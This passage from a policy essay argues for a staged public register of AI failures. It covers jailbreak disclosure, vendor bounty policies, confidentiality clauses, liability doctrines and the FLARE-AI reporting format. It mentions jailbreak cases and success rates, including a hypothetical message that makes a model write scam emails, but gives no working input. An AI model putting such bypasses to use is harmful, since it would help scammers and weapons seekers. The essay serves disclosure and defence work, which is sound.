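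News that a jailbreak exists can spread even faster. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US government within three days of the model's release, and Axios reported on it a day later. The episode suggests that a developer can't count on keeping a serious jailbreak quiet, though it didn't involve a working input leaking to criminals.

A developer with hundreds of business customers would therefore do better to send them a notice that leaves out the working input and includes the other five kinds of detail. That notice would leak just as easily, but the leak would do much less harm. For the same reason, the developer would have little reason to keep the notice private once it had done what it could to fix the problem.

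### Whether developers accept reports of jailbreaks

A duty to publish would apply only to jailbreaks that developers have confirmed, and many developers don't invite reports of them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* gives the best count. It covers 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. A search of the vendors' websites, the main platforms for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and the wider web turned up flaw-reporting policies or contact details for 168 vendors. It found no way to report a flaw to the other 96.

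Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Three of them accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. By contrast, vendors accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine cases where they mentioned it, and reports of prompt injection in ten of 14. Vendors seem more willing to accept reports of flaws that break an ordinary security rule, such as the rule that one customer can't see another's data.

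Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fixing them fully "may be completely infeasible". The first reason is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into telling a rude joke, but not when a user gets it to write scam emails to other people. The second is a reason not to promise a complete fix, but a developer could still record the report and block what it can.

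Eleven mentions is a small number, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks may still accept reports of them, and the researchers could not see the terms of private programmes. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found a similar pattern in August 2026, when Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

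OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly those that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The earlier version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), put all prompts, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's bounty has similar terms, which cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

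After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It doesn't pay researchers, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. This is closer to how Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws. When it finds one in someone else's product, it generally aims to publish the details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or once a fix is out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure led Anthropic to open the new channel, since the company still runs a closed programme for the weapons jailbreaks.

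### What developers share with one another

Developers that won't publish jailbreaks may still share them with competitors. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can use the shared information only for nine purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing models.

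In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange "jailbreak repositories" in confidence, and that the information had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly they had fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much members use the agreement.

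This is a sensible response to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Six members are also much more likely to keep a secret than 500 customers. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3%. But a jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on models from SpaceXAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, which are not members. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The bank and the small lender would still receive no warning unless a member chose to give them one.

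The forum also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or reporting duties. It has an interest in limiting regulation of its members, but the concern is reasonable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also business customers of Anthropic, because they sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A law requiring Anthropic to publish every known failure it disclosed to business customers could therefore apply to the working jailbreaks it shares with those three companies. Unless the law exempted the working inputs, Anthropic would have a good reason to stop sharing them.

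## Confidentiality clauses and the legal duty to warn

The bank in the earlier example has read the developer's letter, but its contract may not let it warn its clients. If the bank stays silent and a client is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the developer did enough by writing to the bank. The prospect of such lawsuits also affects how willing developers are to put failures in writing.

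### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, treat information as confidential if one side labels it confidential or if "a party would reasonably understand" it to be. A customer can share such information only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it and are bound by similar duties, which excludes the bank's clients. The restriction continues after the contract ends, and Anthropic can tell the customer to destroy its copies.

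The terms don't mention known failures. If a letter like the bank's were marked "confidential", the bank could not forward it. Without the label, whether the bank could forward it would depend on whether a reasonable company would understand it to be confidential, and the bank's lawyers would probably advise caution.

One exception to the confidentiality clause lets a customer disclose anything it worked out independently, so a bank that found the fault in its own tests could tell its clients. But once the bank has read the developer's letter, it might struggle to prove that its tests did not rely on it. A private notice could therefore leave a customer less free to speak than no notice at all. Another exception lets customers disclose whatever a law or court order requires, so a law that made the bank warn its clients would override the clause without anyone renegotiating the contract.

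OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its standard contract, defined confidential information in almost the same way and had similar exceptions. OpenAI has since replaced them with a services agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the version dated 1 December 2025 was still in use in late May 2026.

Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's older ones prohibit customers from publishing the results of their own tests. Oracle, by contrast, began to forbid customers to publish test results without its permission in the 1980s, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which its database did badly. Other database companies copied the ban, which lawyers still call a "DeWitt clause".

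A customer may find it harder to run certain tests than to publish the results. In an agreement posted by Carahsoft, which resells software to American government bodies, OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A bank that tried a reported jailbreak on its own chatbot might break that rule even if it published nothing.

Anthropic does require its customers to give users one warning, that factual statements in a model's output may be false and that users should check them independently. The bank could comply with a line of small print under the chat window. The warning is sensible, but it applies to every model and would not tell a client that fees from long tables are a particular problem.

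### Gag clauses in hospital software

American hospitals used to face tighter restrictions on sharing information about their software. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and large suppliers of electronic health records, and reported that all but one contained a clause that could keep a wide range of information secret. Critics called these "gag clauses". The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had warned in 2011 that such clauses made it harder to share information about risks to patients. A hospital that found a confusing drug-ordering screen might hesitate to show it to another hospital with the same software.

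Congress banned these clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The detailed rule, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, prohibits suppliers of certified software from restricting communication about six subjects, including the software's usability and security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, and users' experiences with it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, reads these subjects broadly. Its *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) confirms that users can discuss workarounds and ways in which the software "did not function as was represented by the developer". For example, a hospital can publish a screenshot that shows the software cutting off the end of a drug's name.

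The strongest protection is for reports to the authorities. A supplier can't restrict a hospital at all when it reports an unsafe condition to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation, even if the report contains confidential information. For other communication, the rule permits five kinds of restriction. Suppliers can:

- restrict what their own employees and contractors disclose
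- keep "non-user-facing" aspects of the software private
- protect intellectual property, as long as the restriction is no broader than necessary
- limit how many screenshots, and how much video, a user shares, and forbid alterations
- keep knowledge gained only from testing before release confidential, though users can discuss the product once it is on sale.

The exception for non-user-facing aspects would matter most for AI models. According to ONC's guide, it can cover source code, algorithms and software documentation. A hospital can therefore describe what its staff saw go wrong, but a supplier could probably stop it from publishing a technical notice about the cause. Under a similar rule for AI, the bank could tell clients that its chatbot had misread long fee tables and now looks up fees another way. The bank might still be unable to post the developer's letter, though few clients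 would need to see it.

The rule took effect on 30 June 2020, but ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) notes that the office did not enforce it until 5 April 2021. Suppliers can't enforce a banned clause in an old contract and must remove it when they next renew or change that contract. Until then, they must tell customers every year that they won't enforce it. ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* is an example.

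ONC can require a supplier that breaks the rule to draw up a plan to correct the problem. ASTP/ONC's *Certification Program Enforcement and Oversight* (2025) explains that it can also suspend or end a product's certification and refuse to certify the supplier's future products. These penalties are serious because hospitals depend on certified software. There seems to be no public case of ONC punishing a supplier over a gag clause. Healthcare Dive reports that the office was preparing notices against suppliers accused of "information blocking", or obstructing the exchange of patients' records. It describes this as the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since Congress banned the practice. The lack of gag clause cases may mean that suppliers are obeying the rule or that nobody is checking. No study appears to have measured whether hospitals now share more information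 about faults.

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised its plan to stop requiring suppliers to give hospitals the 31 "source attributes" of predictive tools, which included known risks and limitations (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026)). The ban on gag clauses appears to remain in force, since the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not list communications among the conditions for developers that it discusses. Hospitals can still talk about the faults they find, but once the change takes effect they will have less information from suppliers to help find them.

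### Whether warning the bank is enough

American law generally makes a manufacturer liable for harm if it failed to give a reasonable warning of a danger it knew or should have known about. Sometimes it can meet this duty by warning someone other than the person at risk. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, for example, a prescription drug manufacturer can warn the doctor instead of the patient.

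The learned intermediary doctrine takes its name from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals case in which the drug chloroquine had damaged a patient's sight. The court called the doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer" and reasoned that a properly warned doctor had an excellent chance of preventing the injury. The manufacturer still lost because it had not warned doctors adequately.

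Courts generally let drug manufacturers warn doctors instead of patients because a doctor knows the patient's history, chooses the drug and has a separate duty to explain its risks. Some courts have made exceptions where these reasons are weaker. They have required direct warnings for mass vaccinations, in which no doctor assesses each person. A Massachusetts court did the same for contraceptive pills in 1985, partly because women took an active part in choosing them and might see a doctor only once a year. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court declined to apply the usual rule to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised directly to patients.

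An AI integrator is more like these exceptions than like an ordinary prescribing doctor. The bank chose one model for all its clients, and nobody there reads each answer before a client acts on it. Many developers also advertise their models to the public. A lawyer who checks a model's summary before giving advice is closer to the doctor, because lawyers exercise judgement in each case and owe the client a professional duty.

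However, unlike a doctor, who cannot alter the drug, the bank can stop the model from handling fees and so protect every client, including those who never read warnings.

The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, which applies to products such as chemicals and industrial materials, fits better. California's Supreme Court set out its version in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which used it to make pipes. William Webb handled the pipes and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Special Electric argued that Johns-Manville, an experienced asbestos company, already knew the dangers.

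The court held that a supplier can meet its duty if it adequately warns the buyer, or sells to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the product's users. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself. Special Electric lost because it had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville in this way.

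The letter to the bank would satisfy the requirement to warn the buyer, but the developer might have trouble showing that it reasonably relied on the bank to warn its clients. The bank has a commercial reason not to alarm them, and it put off the repair until the next quarter. A developer whose contract prohibits customers from passing on a warning can hardly argue that it relied on them to do so. The developer could reasonably reply that it has no way to contact the bank's clients itself. A public register would weaken that reply by giving developers an easy way to reach at least some end users, though a court might doubt that a register entry is an effective warning if nobody reads it.

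No American appeals court seems to have applied either doctrine to an AI developer. Courts are still deciding whether AI software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, after a teenage user's suicide. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on those points in that case.

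The client who repaid a loan because of a wrong figure would probably not benefit from a ruling on either doctrine. American product liability law generally covers injury and property damage, and most courts don't let people use it to recover purely financial losses. The client would usually have to rely on contract or consumer law, and the obvious defendant would be the bank. For decisions covered by Colorado's new act, the law divides fault between developers and deployers.

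### A warranty against known hidden defects

Contract law could also give developers a reason to disclose failures. In 2010 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence many courts, published its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. Under one principle, anyone who supplies software for payment would have to guarantee that it has "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware" at the time of the transfer. The guarantee would extend to everyone in the normal chain of distribution, and the supplier couldn't exclude it by contract. A defect is no longer hidden once the supplier tells the buyer about it.

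That would be a considerable change from developers' current terms. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate or free of errors. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found similar disclaimers in the terms of all five developers it examined, and concluded that they gave business customers no enforceable assurance of quality. Contracts have changed since then. Anthropic, for instance, has dropped a requirement, reported by the institute, that business customers cover it against essentially any claim arising from their access. But it still generally limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the bank paid a developer $200,000 a year on such terms and had to refund clients $300,000, it would bear at least $100,000 of the loss itself, and it might recover nothing because the contract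 also excludes indirect losses.

Under the institute's principle, a developer could not rely on its disclaimer if it knew about the misread fee table when the bank signed up and did not tell the bank. The principle would not cover a fault discovered after the transfer, although it is unclear when the transfer occurs if a customer buys continuous access to a service. It would also encourage private notices more than public ones, since a developer could protect itself against the bank's claim by telling the bank.

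The software industry opposed the principle. In May 2009 Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, an open-source group that was not a natural ally of Microsoft, jointly asked the institute to delay its vote. They objected that the principles would override terms companies had freely agreed to and cause uncertainty and needless lawsuits. Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, the law professors who drafted the principles, answered that the guarantee largely restated existing law against concealing a defect. The guarantee also exempts software that people give away, which should have reassured most open-source developers.

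The industry's concern about uncertainty was reasonable, because complex software usually ships with hundreds of known bugs and a supplier would have to decide which were "material" and "hidden". This would be harder for AI developers, because the same fault may appear with one phrasing and not with another. Still, they would have to disclose only the serious defects they knew about, which is a much smaller task than listing everything that might go wrong. The principle has no force unless a court adopts it, and few seem to have done so, so the prediction of needless lawsuits is largely untested.

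### Whether publication would make developers less candid

Opponents of a duty to publish can argue that it would leave everyone less informed about failures. Publishing a failure creates evidence that the developer knew about it, which is often what a claimant most needs to prove. To avoid this, a developer might describe faults vaguely, brief customers by phone, leave suspected faults unconfirmed or stop looking for them.

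Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell formalized the point about testing in a 2012 article, *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies can pay to learn how risky their products are. Mandatory disclosure helps customers use what the companies already know, but companies may learn more in the first place if they can keep bad news to themselves.

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million. The model has a 70% chance of passing, which would bring in $2 million in extra business, and a 30% chance that the test confirms a fault. Publishing the fault would cost the developer $5 million in lost business. If the developer can keep the fault quiet, the test has an expected gain of $0.4 million (0.7 × 2 − 1), so the developer runs it. If the developer must publish, the test has an expected loss of $1.1 million (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 − 1), so the developer doesn't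 run it.

The effect depends on who pays for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell found that it could arise when companies were not liable or were liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful, mandatory and voluntary disclosure had the same results. Customers who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid a risky product, so the company loses fewer sales when bad news comes out. Real customers may not expect full compensation, though. Developers also have reasons to test that my example leaves out, such as finding faults in time to fix them.

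The best evidence that fear of lawsuits makes people write less comes from General Motors. In his investigation of the ignition switch, Valukas found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. He found no written policy against taking notes. A 2008 GM training presentation, which NHTSA made public in 2014, advised staff to avoid words such as "defect". However, GM never had a duty to publish its internal notes. Staff worried about what might come out in court or in an investigation, and keeping notices to customers private would not have removed that worry.

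Vehicle law also gives some reason to doubt that companies would stop writing to customers if they had to publish their notices. Carmakers have had to give NHTSA their bulletins since 1974 and still send it thousands a year, because dealers can't repair cars without instructions. AI developers similarly need to tell customers how to work around a fault. The GM case suggests that companies would be more likely to make their wording vaguer.

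Aviation shows that a reporting system can protect the people who report problems and still publish their reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. An AI register could give the same protection to employees who report faults, but it would have to name the model to be useful.

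Some evidence also suggests that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. The hospitals also disclosed errors privately to the patients they had harmed and offered them money, which is quite different from publishing a fault where any lawyer can read it.

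A published warning can also help a developer in court. If the warning was adequate and reached the right people, a claim for failure to warn should fail, and an integrator that ignored it may bear more of the blame. American federal courts also generally don't let a claimant use a warning issued after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule exists so that companies don't put off safety improvements for fear of seeming to admit fault. But a claimant can use the warning for other purposes, and the rule doesn't cover injuries that happen after the warning. A warning also doesn't normally excuse a developer that could have fixed the fault at reasonable cost.

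No study seems to have measured whether AI developers test less, or write less down, when they have to publish what they find.

### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software such as AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that strict liability would weaken the objection about testing. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable as well as the company that built it into the final product, so a claim could reach a model's developer. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

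The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses in explaining what the directive means for companies that sell AI agents. The bank's client would therefore get nothing under it. A patient who took the wrong dose because a medical chatbot misread a table could have a claim against both the company that offered the chatbot and the model's developer.

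That patient might also be able to see the developer's private notices. If claimants present enough facts to make their case plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, though it must protect trade secrets. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this change the directive's most significant innovation. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that hides an existing notice could therefore make its position worse, but the rule does less to deter developers from leaving faults unrecorded.

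Publishing a warning would give a developer only limited protection from liability. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer that controls a model after release can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, so it has a strong reason to keep looking for dangerous faults.

EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the changeover, so older models will largely stay under the previous law.

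A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more for people who lose money. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including financial claims where national law allows them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, but a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

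### Liability bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Developers could be liable for defective design or for failing to warn, and could not use their contracts to escape that liability unreasonably. The bill would make it riskier for developers to stay silent about a known fault, but it would not create a register or require them to publish each notice.

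The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure. Borrowing the reasoning of the learned-intermediary doctrine, it would make a developer immune from civil claims over a model's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the model's design instructions and a model card, which is similar to a system card. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes, and update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

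Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The RISE Act comes closer to rewarding developers for disclosing known failures, but it would not cover the bank's chatbot, because no professional stands between the model and the client. If a law firm used the model, the developer would have to describe its failure modes to the lawyer, but the lawyer could decide not to mention them to the client, who could no longer sue the developer.

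## How a duty to publish known failures could work

Lawmakers could let developers warn only their business customers, or they could require developers to send each warning to a regulator too, publish it at once, or publish it in stages. The choice matters most for jailbreaks. A fault like the misread fee table gives an attacker almost nothing to use, so there is little reason to delay telling the bank's clients about it.

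### The four designs compared

No AI law has yet tested any of these designs. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how similar rules have worked for cars, drugs and software.

| Design | Who benefits | What attackers gain | Cost | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | Business customers, and end users whose supplier acts on the warning | Little, unless a notice leaks | Lowest | By staying silent, if the law requires a warning at all |
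| Regulator as well | Business customers, and the public if the regulator acts | Little, though the regulator could also leak | Low for developers, but the regulator needs staff to read the notices | By warning customers in ways that leave no copy |
| Immediate publication | Anyone who checks the register | Working jailbreaks, before there is a fix | Low to file, but high in security and legal risk | By leaving no copy, with more reason to do so |
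| Staged publication | Anyone who checks the register, though later for jailbreaks | A general description of a weakness | Highest to run, because someone must rule on delays | By leaving no copy, or by calling an ordinary fault a security risk |

A customers-only rule is the best way to get frank technical advice to the people who can act on it. If every customer acted promptly, end users would seldom need to know about the failures. The rule fails when a customer puts the work off until the next quarter, as the bank did.

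A regulator could notice patterns that no single customer can see. If three developers separately warned their customers about failures on long tables, the regulator could ask other developers to test for the same fault. It could also warn the public when customers did nothing, as national response teams can under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. But the FDA kept millions of medical device reports from the public under a similar arrangement, so the law would need to set a deadline for the regulator to release each notice.

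Immediate publication is the simplest design because nobody has to decide what is dangerous. A small lender also learns of a fault on the same day as a large bank. This design suits reliability failures and usage caveats, but publishing a working jailbreak immediately would be reckless.

Under staged publication, developers would publish reliability failures and usage caveats almost immediately, and jailbreaks after an embargo. This gives developers a reason to call embarrassing faults security matters, which is the design's weakness. It still does best overall on the four tests, mainly because one letter can contain several kinds of information and this design can treat each kind differently.

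### Who must publish, and when

The staged rule below combines parts of the vehicle, drug and software systems. No legislature has adopted it, and no published proposal contains it. Its numbers are suggestions that a legislature could reasonably change.

The rule could cover every company that sells access to a model, or only the largest. H.R. 8094, the bill in Congress, has a threshold of 10 million monthly users. This is a sensible measure of how many people a fault could hurt, but it would exclude a developer whose medical model serves 300 hospitals. The rule could include that developer by also covering any with at least 100 business customers. The bill also has a threshold for computing power, which is less useful here because a model trained with little computing power can misread a fee table as easily as one trained with far more.

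The rule should also apply to companies that sell other businesses a product built around a model. Microsoft traced the Copilot email fault to its own code, so a rule limited to faults in the model would not have covered it.

The duty would begin when a company tells more than one business customer about the same failure, by any means. Waiting for a second customer would let a developer work through a problem with one customer's engineers before it knows whether anyone else has it. The vehicle rule also applies only to messages with more than one recipient. Messages to contractors who test the model would not count, nor would messages to other developers under a safety agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's. Messages to early-access customers would start to count at the model's general release, when the developer would have to publish an entry for any failure it had not fixed.

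Developers now decide which failures to confirm, so the law needs a test based on their actions. A failure could count as confirmed once the developer has reproduced it or told customers to change something because of it. The letter to the bank meets both conditions. A message saying that the company is looking into reports of wrong figures meets neither, though the developer could still publish the problem as a suspected failure.

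The law should require a developer to report how many times it tried to reproduce a fault and how many times the fault occurred. It should let the developer choose the number of attempts, because faults vary so much in frequency.

### What may stay secret, and for how long

Under the staged rule, reliability failures and usage caveats would go on the register within five days of the notice that triggers the duty. For a jailbreak or another fault an attacker could use, the entry would appear when a fix is out or after 60 days, whichever comes first.

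Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, already works in a similar way. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, it generally publishes security flaws within 60 days of telling the developer. It decides case by case on "behavioral flaws", such as flattery or deception. One factor is whether public knowledge would help consumers pick safer products without meaningfully helping attackers. That factor would favour publishing the misread fee table at once.

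The policy defines a security flaw as one with a feasible technical fix, so the 60-day limit does not clearly apply to a jailbreak that nobody can fix. That may suit a non-profit that can use its own judgement. But a legal embargo should end on a set date whether or not there is a fix, because otherwise the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix could stay secret indefinitely.

Even after the embargo, the developer could withhold the input that triggers a failure, as well as the cause if that is a trade secret. If a jailbreak gets the model to help with weapons of mass harm, the developer could also withhold the general type of jailbreak. It would still have to publish that the failure exists, which versions are affected and what customers can do about it.

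The developer should make the first decision about what to withhold, because it knows the most about the failure. OpenAI's plan for handling software flaws found by AI similarly lets the people who maintain the software decide who learns first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). But a developer has an interest in hiding its failures, so someone outside the company should be able to see the full version and overrule the developer.

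*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends similar limits for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further for jailbreaks by having an independent clearinghouse grade each one, tell all affected developers at the same time and publish figures on how long repairs take. No such body exists yet, so a law could not rely on one at first.

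The outside reviewer would need criteria and could adapt some from MLCommons. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They also asked whether attackers lack information rather than materials. These questions would let the reviewer distinguish a jailbreak for scam emails, which criminals can already write, from one for biological weapons, where a lack of specialist knowledge is a major obstacle.

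### FLARE-AI and the contents of an entry

A register needs a standard form, and FLARE-AI is probably the best one to build on. It follows a proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) for a centre that would pass reports of AI flaws to everyone affected.

FLARE-AI takes reports from outsiders, such as a researcher who has found a jailbreak. Its form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For all other reports, the first two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to and which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory.

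The system then produces a machine-readable file and, if the reporter wishes, sends it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Developers get the full technical details, while incident databases get only the public information. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of the consultation, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found.

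People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted detail, so most fields are optional. The consultation also led to an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model, and to separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or gets flaws fixed sooner. It is also voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues did not design it for legal compliance.

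A register could use FLARE-AI's file format and its labels for models, versions and access routes, but it would need different compulsory fields. In their sample report, Longpre and colleagues describe the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon". From that, the bank could not tell whether to expect one wrong fee a day or one a year. The table lists suitable fields, with a hypothetical entry for the misread fee table.

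| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, version and access route | Model M, versions 4.1 and 4.2, bought directly from the developer |
| What goes wrong | The model takes a figure from the wrong row, and its answer gives no sign of the mistake |
| Conditions | Tables of more than about 50 rows |
| How often | 50 wrong answers in 10,000 attempts |
| What users can do | Have ordinary software look up any figure that someone might act on |
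| Possible harm | Financial loss |
| Status | Not fixed |
| Dates | Confirmed 2 March; customers told 4 March; published 9 March |
| Withheld | The suspected cause, as a trade secret |

If a developer reports 50 errors in 10,000 attempts, readers can work out that the true error rate is probably between one in 280 and one in 160, at least for questions like those the developer asked.

For jailbreaks, the entry could also include a severity score. The score could come from Anthropic's draft scale or from the shared rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens that rating to the standard score for software flaws. There seems to be no comparable scale for wrong answers, so those entries would have to describe the possible harm in words.

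### Updates, withdrawal and penalties

Each entry for a model would carry over to the next version until the developer showed that the failure no longer occurred, because failures can persist between versions. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model.

A developer needs many tests to show that a rare failure has gone. If it asks 600 table questions and gets no wrong figures, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 200, which is only a little better than the original rate. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 correct answers in a row. The entry would then stay on the register, marked as fixed, because some customers would still be using the old version. If the developer withdrew an entry as mistaken, it would have to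 leave a note explaining why.

Severity scores would need updating too. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Penalties should be heavier for hiding a failure than for describing it badly. Developers could pay a fine for each day an entry is late, as carmakers can, and a much larger one for deliberately concealing a failure. They should pay nothing for an honest mistake that they correct promptly, because a fine would give them another reason to put as little as possible in writing. The regulator could also publish an overdue entry itself, which would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

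### Three cases

Microsoft alerted administrators to the Copilot email fault on 3 February 2026. The ordinary deadline for vehicle bulletins, five working days after the end of the month, would have fallen on 6 March, more than two weeks after the story reached the general press. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 8 February, five days before the first known article. An embargo would not have been justified, because an attacker could have made little use of the fault and Microsoft was already sending out a fix.

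Publishing earlier would have achieved little if Microsoft had simply released its vague first alert. The compulsory fields would have helped more, because Microsoft would have had to mention the confidential labels and the affected folders. It could have added the start date later, once it knew.

The second case is a jailbreak that the developer can only partly block. Suppose that it tells its business customers on 1 July about a message that makes its model write scam emails. The embargo would end on 30 August, and the public entry might then read:

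> A single crafted message can make the March and June versions write scam emails in the style of a named company. It works in about 30 in 100 attempts, or one in 100 with the strict filter on. An outside tester has confirmed these figures. Businesses should turn the filter on and watch for bulk requests for emails. There is no complete fix. The developer has withheld the crafted message.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already publishes similar figures for named models while keeping its test questions private. For example, it puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. MLCommons is more cautious and does not publish results for individual models by type of harm. A reviewer could reasonably follow either approach for weapons, but the success rate for scam emails should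 be public.

The duty has to distinguish usage caveats that give routine advice from those that describe known failures. "The model can make mistakes, so check important facts" is routine because it applies to every model and contains nothing the developer has found. "Do not use version 4.2 to read fees from tables of more than 50 rows, because it sometimes takes the wrong row" describes a known failure, so it belongs on the register.

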